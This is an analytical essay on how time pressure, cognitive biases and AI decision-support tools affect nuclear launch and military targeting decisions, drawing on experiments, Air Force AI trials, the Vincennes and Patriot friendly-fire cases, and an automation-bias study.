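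Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested a deliberate delay in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Rejecting a low offer therefore punishes the proposer at the second player's own expense, which distantly resembles retaliation. Players accepted fewer than 20 percent of low offers when they had to answer immediately, and 60 to 80 percent after a delay of about ten minutes.

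That is a very large effect, and later work has only partly confirmed it. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015) tested a 24-hour delay in a large internet experiment. The delay reduced rejections when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but made no difference when they were dividing small amounts of cash. Cooling off may therefore work better when punishing someone means giving up a lot. That would be encouraging, but the stakes in the experiment were far lower than in a nuclear war.

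Keith Payne's deadline also doesn't translate directly into a president's. Seven minutes is more than enough time to identify a spanner in a photograph, but the president's question is far harder. Of these intervals, Grimm and Mengel's ten minutes is the closest to the time a missile alarm allows, but their result has replicated least cleanly.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Political scientist Sharon Weiner and nuclear weapons researcher Moritz Kütt built a virtual reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit to study the decision more directly. They collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped produce the simulation.

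Participants put on a headset, take the oath as president and then learn that missiles are on the way. They have 15 minutes before the American silo missiles are destroyed. Briefings take up most of that time. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles puts the time to decide at seven minutes, the same as in Blair's timetable. Participants choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a notice from IFSH, Kütt's institute in Hamburg.

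Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched, often escalating the conflict, even when advisers had warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Earlier, in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most people had picked an escalatory option and very few had decided not to respond, which suggests a smaller share than the third who did not launch in Riles's account. The two statements may cover different groups, or the balance may have shifted as more people took part.

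Weiner told Riles that people in the simulation fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and protect military assets rather than human lives. The clock may encourage this. It counts down to the loss of the silo missiles, so saving them looks like the purpose of the decision, even though the president could retaliate later from submarines.

In a seminar abstract, Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the research as one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming strike. The launch rate alone can't establish that, though it may be right. Retaliating against what looks like a real attack may be a terrible choice, but it isn't a plain mistake like calling a spanner a gun in Keith Payne's experiment, because official deterrence policy is to threaten such retaliation.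 The summaries also don't describe a comparison group that faced the same attack with an hour to think, and without one it is hard to say how many of the launches were due to time pressure. People who have put on a headset to experience a nuclear crisis may also feel that they are supposed to do something.

The *Nuclear Biscuit* deposit (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what people did in the simulation and of the interviews afterwards, set for release in December 2025. These should let other researchers look for answers in the participants' own words. The deposit record lists no related publication.

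### What changes when the menu changes

The president can always refuse every option that officers present, but the briefing may not mention this. Weiner wondered whether a leader under stress would think of refusing, and ran a survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list of options included "don't launch" than when it contained only strikes with different death tolls.

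When not launching was listed as an option, some people who would otherwise have picked the least deadly strike chose not to launch. Weiner concludes that they had wanted this all along but lacked the presence of mind to ask for it. Listing the option may instead have made it seem respectable enough to choose. Either way, an adviser who leaves it off the list affects the result, though the article gives no percentages to show by how much.

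Adding a nuclear option can change choices too. Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024 for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026). Participants read a mock news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They could continue the war and lose up to 40,000 American troops, depending on the version, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Half read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and half that it would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again among the ground war and both strikes.

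The researchers expected a decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes the one beside it look better. A strike that kills 100,000 people might seem unthinkable alone but restrained next to one that kills 2 million. Post and colleagues report that the longer list of options increased the number of people willing to use a nuclear weapon, and that 37.4 percent of respondents changed their preference when the less deadly strike became available.

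The 37.4 percent includes both people who switched from the ground war to the smaller nuclear strike and people who switched from the larger strike to the smaller one, which spared 1.9 million people. Only the first group crossed the nuclear threshold, so the figure isn't the share of people who went nuclear because of the new set of options. Respondents also answered twice, and the second question was introduced as a revised military plan, which may have prompted some of them to reconsider.

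Haste probably explains none of this, because the instructions asked participants to read the story carefully. A menu of options can apparently influence people even when they are comfortable at home. Time pressure would presumably strengthen the effect, since it takes time to think of an option that nobody has mentioned, but the survey didn't test that. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. The experiments support adding "do not launch" better than adding "pause and verify", which Weiner's survey, as reported, did not include.

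### McDermott's four biases

In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), Rose McDermott, a political scientist who also worked on the Iran surveys, describes four biases that could distort nuclear decisions, especially in countries where one person rules with few constraints. The table separates her examples, which range from laboratory findings to her own reading of recent politics.

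| Bias | What it means | Evidence about people in general | What McDermott infers about leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Being more certain than accurate | In simulated war games, overconfident players attacked more often | Rulers surrounded by loyalists rarely hear that they are wrong |
| Planning fallacy | Expecting one's own plans to go too well | People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not other people's | Putin expected to win in Ukraine in three days |
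| Illusion of validity | Trusting a prediction because it makes a good story | People rated nuclear war as more likely when they heard how it might start | Leaders trust personal meetings over a country's record |
| Prominence effect | Favouring the value that is easiest to defend | People rank safety above other values when they justify a choice | A leader may retaliate before considering the consequences |

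The evidence is strongest for overconfidence, which researchers have found in many fields. One study McDermott cites, by Jeffrey Friedman, covers about 2,000 national security officials. The evidence is weakest for the prominence effect, for which she cites a law review article by Slovic and describes no experiment. Her claims about particular leaders are interpretations that may well be correct, but Putin is an easy example to choose after the invasion went badly, and a list of overconfident leaders who failed leaves out those who were equally confident and won.

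In *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*, a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, McDermott says that most people have these biases most of the time, but not everyone does. She also treats the popular division between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking as a useful shorthand rather than an exact description of how the mind works.

Only part of her argument concerns time pressure. The planning fallacy causes harm over the months when a government is preparing a war, and people are overconfident with or without a deadline. But she argues that time pressure makes people rely on quick, emotional judgement when they most need the slower kind. Slovic and Lin (2020) similarly argue that the fast reactions that helped people survive in caves still work well today, except when the stakes are high.

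The illusion of validity bears most directly on a missile alarm. In a study by Scott Plous that McDermott describes, people thought a nuclear war that followed a clash between NATO and the Soviet Union was more likely than a nuclear war of any kind. This can't be right, because the first is one way the second could happen. A false alarm that fits a plausible story could be persuasive for the same reason. The false attack of November 1979 looked plausible in this way, unlike the random numbers of June 1980. Asking whether an attack makes sense is therefore a good way to reject an alarm, but it does little to confirm one.

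### When a fast judgement is a good one

Many people make excellent decisions in seconds. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as a type they had seen before, thought of one thing to do, imagined how it would go and did it unless they foresaw a problem. Forcing them to list alternatives could waste time and might even lead to a worse decision.

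Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out why they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people can trust a quick judgement only if the situation contains regular patterns and they have learned those patterns through long practice with good feedback. McDermott gives the example of weather forecasters, who become good at predicting rain because they do it every day and soon find out whether they were right. They have more trouble with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are rarer.

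A president facing a missile attack meets neither condition. Nobody has ever seen a large nuclear attack, and a president who is wrong won't get a second chance. Political success may even do harm. McDermott expects leaders whose instincts brought them to power to trust those instincts in matters where they have no experience.

The officers who watch the sensors are in a better position, because the thousands of routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted gave them constant practice with harmless detections. When an alarm looks wrong to such an officer, that feeling rests on some experience, as Petrov's distrust of his new satellite system did. Officers have no comparable experience of real attacks to support a feeling that an alarm is real. Exercises help, but they teach crews to recognise an attack as the exercise writers imagine it.

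### When extra time makes judgement worse

More time to deliberate doesn't help a group whose members have stopped disagreeing. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in the early 1970s to describe close-knit groups whose members keep quiet about their doubts to preserve agreement. One of his main examples was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion, and he used Kennedy's later handling of the Cuban missile crisis to show how a group could avoid the problem. His evidence came mostly from historical cases, and attempts to reproduce groupthink in the laboratory have had mixed results.

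A related finding, group polarisation, has firmer experimental support. When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, their views tend to become more extreme. Advisers who all suspect an attack could therefore become more certain after a few extra hours of discussion, without having learned anything new.

An individual can go wrong in the same way. McDermott notes that people find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they might be wrong, and that they look for information that confirms what they believe. With more time, someone who starts with a bad guess can collect more support for it. Brzezinski's experience with the night-time calls is consistent with this, since only new information changed his mind.

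The usual remedy is to give someone the job of objecting. McDermott recommends this but warns that groups can ignore or exclude the objector. In 1980 President Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed a planned mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. Carter grew frustrated and, by McDermott's account, held the decisive meetings when he knew Vance couldn't attend. Carter had time to hear the objections but used his control of the schedule to avoid an argument, which is easier for a president with more time.

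### From students and online volunteers to presidents

Most of this research was done on people who will never command nuclear weapons. *Reactions to nuclear weapons threat*, in which the German institute IWM describes its review of research on how people respond to nuclear weapons, finds that many studies are isolated efforts with limited generalisability. A president has advisers, briefings and a sense of responsibility that an online volunteer lacks, and the volunteer knows that nobody will die because of their decision.

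Post and colleagues reply that presidents and generals have the same kind of brain as everyone else, and that expertise doesn't protect people from these biases. Joshua Kertzer (2022) provides some independent support. He compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair from the same treatment given to political elites and to the general public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups. But his review covered political decisions in general, not decisions made in minutes while missiles are in flight.

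The closest evidence from real leaders is Holsti's study of 1914. He found that leaders under stress came to see only one option. This matches the laboratory work on narrowed attention, although rigid mobilisation plans may partly explain why the leaders saw only one.

Even a perfect survey would describe the average person, but in a country with sole authority the decision depends on one individual. The Iran survey suggests that individuals differ a great deal. It measured eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer, and each one predicted support for a nuclear strike. Post and colleagues found that highly punitive people who said they had compared the two death tolls were 25 times more likely to choose the smaller strike than people without those traits. Many of them considered it the moral choice because it would save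 American troops. More time to deliberate might not change the mind of a president who thought the same way.

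## Does AI give leaders more time or take it away?

A decision-support system is software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options, while a person still formally makes the decision. Faster software may give a leader more time to deliberate, but officials may also use the saved time to act earlier or take on more decisions. Trials show that the software is very fast. There is less evidence from recent wars, but it suggests that armed forces have mostly used the saved time to do more.

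### What is in use and what is planned

Most of the AI the Pentagon is adopting has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat". Some work on nuclear uses continues, such as defending NC3 against cyberattacks, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

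In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force that would use AI decision support for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

One project closely resembles an early-warning system. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a request to companies for software that would combine radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. An analyst could check each alert, or the software could send it directly to other machines.

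| Use of AI | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and planning for conventional war | In use, including in the 2026 war with Iran |
| Cybersecurity for NC3 | In progress |
| Tools that propose battle plans | In trials |
| Combining missile-threat data within seconds | Requested from companies in September 2026 |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people should keep control |

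These pledges still allow a great deal of automation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a hypothetical system in which software processes all the sensor data and sends a high-confidence recommendation straight to the president, with no other person involved. The president would still decide, so the country would technically have kept its pledge, but the president would have no other information. Outsiders can't tell how close any country is to such a system, because no government has made public how it uses AI in nuclear command.

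AI can also influence a nuclear decision from outside NC3. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"* that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about going to war, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. They expect leaders to use it more directly soon.

### The Air Force trials

Since 2025 the US Air Force has compared how well people and software plan battles in a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Developer teams build tools in a couple of weeks, and battle managers try them on simulated problems, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against targets.

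| Trial | People alone | AI tools | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | – | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the DASH 2 tools were 400 times faster than humans, measured in plans produced per unit of time. A commander waiting for a set of plans to choose from would have waited about 1/120 as long.

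Major General Robert Claude, who gave reporters the times from DASH 2, said that some of the AI's plans wouldn't have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor a weapon needs in certain weather. Henley was more positive in the Air Force release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, and reported that the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if the people also produced unworkable plans, as they did in DASH 3.

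The DASH 3 figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The 97 percent figure is for the best tool from seven teams, so it is weak evidence of how a typical one performs. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, which may partly explain why the people did so badly. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand. The trial therefore can't show whether the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake Claude described.

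Even a tool that is right 97 percent of the time needs checking. If its errors are independent, about one in four lists of ten plans will contain at least one that won't work.

### Why a slow picture is dangerous

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". A stronger, practical argument is that AI could cut delays that don't help leaders decide. Breaking Defense reported in its account of Mineiro's debate that military operations centres can still depend on staff officers who type in information by hand or read it out over secure phones.

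Software that compared every new track with launch notices and a catalogue of orbiting objects could probably have identified within seconds the falling rocket body that caused an alarm in October 1979 and the Norwegian rocket that caused another in January 1995.

The false attack of November 1979 is harder to judge, because an AI's assessment would have depended on where it got its data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything a real attack would produce. An AI fed by the command centre's display would have been fooled, but one connected directly to the radars and satellites might have noticed sooner than the officers did that the sensor data didn't match the display.

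Mineiro's opponent in the debate, Paul Scharre, objected that nobody has data from a nuclear war on which to train such a system. It might work well for years in peacetime, earn people's trust and then fail in the first real crisis. This objection applies most strongly to software that judges whether an attack is under way, and less to software that checks launch notices, which doesn't need data from a nuclear war.

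### Earlier answers and longer menus

A faster answer can make people expect a decision sooner. Blair described officers pressing the president for a quick authorisation. If they reach the president with a confident report six minutes sooner, they may expect an order six minutes sooner. In a crisis that lasts for days, missile flight time does not set the deadline, so a briefing that is ready on Tuesday instead of Thursday may just move the meeting to Tuesday.

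AI also gives leaders more to read. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Reading 300 solutions at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes. In practice the software would rank them, and the ranking would determine which ones a commander saw.

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. They don't think better accuracy would solve this. In one example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets the movement as a threat.

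Slovic and Lin's evidence is the Iran survey, which gave respondents explicit casualty figures. About 30 percent chose a nuclear strike when they saw only one casualty figure, and 40 percent did when they saw both. The survey didn't involve AI, so their claim about what AI would add is an inference from it.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think that human review breaks down when decisions come too quickly. Their essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* is named after a television comedy scene in which two women can't wrap chocolates as fast as a conveyor belt delivers them, so they start hiding them in their clothes. Hill and Gerras predict that officers who fall behind a stream of AI recommendations will also improvise, while formally remaining in control. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, or accept whatever the software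 suggests. They may also change its settings without permission so that it shows them less information or handles more cases alone.

Witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September 2026, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments* (Galetta, De Simone and Franco, 2026), a review of 388 sources, describes the same shift, concluding that people move from deliberating to validating machine-generated options. A review like this can show that many authors see the shift, but not how often it happens.

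Hill and Gerras think armed forces will probably end up letting machines make lethal decisions alone, because people cause the bottleneck. That may follow in a battle between thousands of drones, which is roughly the case they have in mind, but not for a president, who faces one enormous decision rather than many small ones. Their argument fits the warning teams better, since software that updates every few seconds could give those teams far more alerts to review.

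A different objection concerns the opponent's AI. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer doubts that any leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life, but thinks that AI makes war between people more likely through three mechanisms:

- **Arms racing.** Governments believe that whoever leads in AI will dominate, so each advance by a rival makes them feel less secure.
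- **Miscalculation.** Deepfakes and faulty outputs mislead leaders, who may also overrate the advantage of striking first, as European leaders did before 1914.
- **Machine speed.** AI helps to steer weapons that leave less time to respond.

Singer's main example of machine speed is the hypersonic glider, which is said to cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes. That figure seems to assume nobody detects the glider until late in its flight. Satellites should still detect the rocket that launches it, even if its target stays uncertain. The general point still holds, because one country's AI can use up the time another country's AI saves.

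### Six minutes, spent three ways

The effect of a faster tool depends on who gets the time it saves. In an example with invented numbers, a country detects missiles at minute 0, and its leader has to give any order by minute 20. Officers need eight minutes to assess the warning and five to brief the leader, which leaves seven for deliberation. An independent radar will report at minute 16. A new tool cuts the assessment from eight minutes to two.

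| What happens to the six minutes | Assessment | Briefing | Deliberation | Time of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no tool | 8 | 5 | 7 | Minute 20 |
| They go to deliberation | 2 | 5 | 13 | Minute 20 |
| They go to an earlier response | 2 | 5 | 7 | Minute 14 |
| An opponent's move removes them | 2 | 5 | 7 | Minute 14 |
| An opponent's move removes them, and the tool fails | 8 | 5 | 1 | Minute 14 |

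If the leader gets all six minutes, the time for deliberation nearly doubles, and the radar report still arrives four minutes before the deadline. Supporters of faster analysis hope for this outcome.

If everyone still expects an order seven minutes after the briefing, the leader gives it at minute 14, having thought for as long as before but without seeing the radar report. In the earlier crisis example, a single alarm made an attack about 50 percent likely, and a second sensor that detected nothing would have brought that back to 1 percent. A leader who gives the order at minute 14 is acting on the 50 percent estimate, so the tool has made the decision worse even though it made no errors.

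The opponent might respond to the tool by moving its missile submarines closer to the coast, so that the missiles arrive six minutes sooner. The leader would be back to seven minutes to decide, and the country would now depend on the tool. If it broke down, or if officers distrusted its answer and repeated the assessment by hand, the leader would have one minute.

Checking an AI tool's assessment also takes time. If the tool saved six minutes and officers spent three of them checking it, only half of the saving would remain, though the review might be worth the time.

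### Where the time went in Gaza and Iran

Armed forces have said little about how they used the time AI saved. The clearest account comes from Gaza, where Israel reportedly used a system called Lavender to select bombing targets. An intelligence officer quoted by Hill and Gerras said they spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another said that 36,000 more targets were always waiting. The time saved there apparently went to handling more targets.

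By Singer's account, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran, or over 350 a day. That total can't show how many they would have struck without AI, or how long anyone considered each one. A later Air Force trial gives a more direct comparison. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an air battle manager praised the new tools, telling the service that one task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour and that with the tools they completed five or six in that time.

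The Iran war also produced a false alarm. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military in spring 2026 saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary of their sources' account, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo, and the chatbot got it wrong. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the error more convincing.

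Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One anonymous source said the episode "almost started a war". CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon didn't comment. If the sources are right, serious checking began only after the military had started to respond. The checking still stopped the operation, partly because ships are slow and officials had time to look again.

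These cases come from conventional operations, in which commanders usually want to strike more targets. A president facing a missile alarm has no next target to move on to, and would either use the saved minutes to deliberate or give an order earlier. No public evidence shows which a president would do.

### Which stages gain from speed

In a half-hour attack, faster assessment could save much less than six minutes, because Blair's timetable allows only three minutes for the first report. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) also expected only incremental gains from AI, since the American warning system is already highly automated. AI models have improved greatly since then, but they can't make the radars detect missiles any earlier.

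There is more time to save in informing the president, because much of that step is spent reaching people and connecting them. AI could prepare a short summary while the call goes through, though better phones and more practice might save just as much time.

Speeding up the steps after the president's decision would also help. Saving a minute in the war room and another in the launch crews' checks would let the president decide at minute 19 instead of minute 17, without removing a second opinion.

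Faster planning would matter little in such an attack, because planners wrote the options years earlier. It could matter a great deal in a regional war lasting days, when the president may want an option that nobody has prepared. A staff that produces a first draft in one minute instead of 19 could spend the 18 minutes saved working out how the enemy would respond.

The saved time should go to the analysts' discussion of whether an attack makes sense and the president's discussion with advisers, but this won't happen automatically. In the invented example, an instruction to wait for the radar report at minute 16 would have protected the decision even if the tool had saved no time.

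## Do people under pressure check what the machine tells them?

A faster warning tool helps only if people notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because no alarm went off. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement.

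Checking takes time, so people in a hurry tend to fall back on whatever they already trust, which may be the screen or their own first impression. Accidents and experiments suggest that people check machines unevenly and are least likely to check a result that fits what they already believe. It is less clear how much haste adds to this, because the main experiments did not vary the deadline on its own.

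### Three aircraft shot down by mistake

American forces have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft in both ways, by ignoring correct data and by believing a false alarm.

| Aircraft | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | What the crew believed | What inquiries concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Under a minute for the captain's final choice | An aircraft climbing | A fighter diving at the ship | Stress may have distorted the crew's reading of the data, but the captain acted reasonably |
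| British Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | A missile that homes in on radars | The same | Generic threat criteria and missing identification codes contributed |
| US Navy F-18, 2003 | Unclear | A ballistic missile | The same | The officer in charge should have stopped the interceptor in flight |

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and headed towards the ship. Iranian fighters also used that airfield. The Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had tracked it for seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The captain, Will Rogers, had known about it for around four minutes.

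The crew first trusted a signal too much. An operator sent an electronic query and received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had aimed the query at the airfield, and it would not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, so the reply may have come from a military plane on the ground. The code never appeared again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the others went on treating it as an F-14.

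They then ignored correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and had recorded a steady climb. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on as a fact. He could have seen the altitude rising by glancing at the console in front of him, but he trusted the men reporting to him and said afterwards, "I had no reason to doubt them."

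A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined the mismatch between the tapes and the crew's memories. They suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of a story rejects data that don't fit it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the admiral who led the investigation also thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

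Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because the aircraft was still approaching and hadn't answered any warnings. Crowe put the main blame on Iran. He was judging his own side, but his point about the unanswered warnings is fair.

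Captain Rogers's adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no electronic emissions confirming it was a fighter. At the speed the aircraft was closing, this gained him nearly two minutes. He was busy with the gunboats and a fouled gun, and the main new information he received was a false report that the aircraft was diving. Waiting had helped Brzezinski during his night-time false alarm because someone called back with correct data, whereas the Vincennes had correct data on board but nobody took it to Rogers.

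*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The investigation contradicts that account. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft, and that this was still left to human judgement. Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew seem to have overlooked that reading rather than considered and rejected it.

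Crowe recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crist suggested a programme to test crews under simulated stress. The Navy later ran a research programme on this, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. A better screen might have helped Rogers, who was watching the gunboats on his, but it is less clear whether it would have helped his adviser, who didn't look at the number in front of him.

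### Patriot and the order that fired a missile

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. It fires only if an operator approves when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether an approaching object was a threat, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. According to Energy Daily, a Royal Air Force board found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, using generic criteria not adapted to the situation in Iraq. Such an attack was unlikely because Iraq had no aircraft flying. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes needed to recognise one of the signals coalition aircraft used.

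Petrov doubted his satellites partly because the attack they reported made little sense. Asking whether the threat was plausible might also have saved the Tornado, but the Patriot crew had much less time to do so and lacked an identification signal that could have shown the aircraft was friendly. Messmer fears that AI will put operators in this position more often, because they may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network whose reasoning they can't reconstruct.

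After the Tornado's loss, commanders added a deliberate delay. They kept the Patriot system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that officers would get a second look before anything fired (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades.

The delay failed when radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the false missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot. The delay worked only as long as everyone remembered that ending it would fire a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the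 Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, similarly found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Mistaking only about one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile was enough for two of Patriot's 11 engagements to hit friendly aircraft. Nuclear warning has the same problem because real attacks are so rare.

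Kahn and colleagues distinguish between an operator's personal bias toward trusting software and following an instruction to trust it. They apply this distinction to Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They think early reports that people had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Their view of the review times contradicts the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each target. If Kahn and colleagues are right, training the reviewers would have changed little, because the commanders had set the standard.

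In 1992, Hawley warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode. He now doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system, because they have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens and then understand the whole situation immediately. A general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control.

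The proposed remedies gave people more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing recommended operating the system manually. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, and the Army began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications. The Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to obtain permission.

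### One bad experience with an AI adviser

An online experiment with 113 people tested for automation bias in a nuclear crisis. Participants read about five invented confrontations between the United States and North Korea, with one minute and 45 seconds for each. They saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch, and decided whether to strike first.

Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of an AI model trained on military data, though the experimenter had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI was reliable every time for one group but failed once for the other, giving an absurdly high risk for a quiet situation.

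In the fifth crisis the indicators looked mild, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The AI's assessment was supposedly based on the same 25 indicators that participants could read for themselves, so it gave them no independent evidence. It was weak grounds for launching even if someone fully believed it. By the formula p > W/(W + D), a 67 percent chance of attack (p) justifies a strike only if wrongly starting a nuclear war (W) is less than about twice as bad as failing to act against a real attack (D). But the AI also gave a recommendation, and the experiment can't show whether that or the estimate persuaded people.

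A single failure during practice brought launches back to the level of the group with no AI. This fits a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore check a more reliable system less, and operators may need to see it fail in training because they will rarely see that at work.

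But the fifth crisis tested only a warning that participants had good reason to doubt. People who have learned to distrust their adviser might also ignore its correct warnings, a serious problem in a real attack. Before recommending this training with confidence, one would want to see how the same group responds to a correct warning that the other indicators missed.

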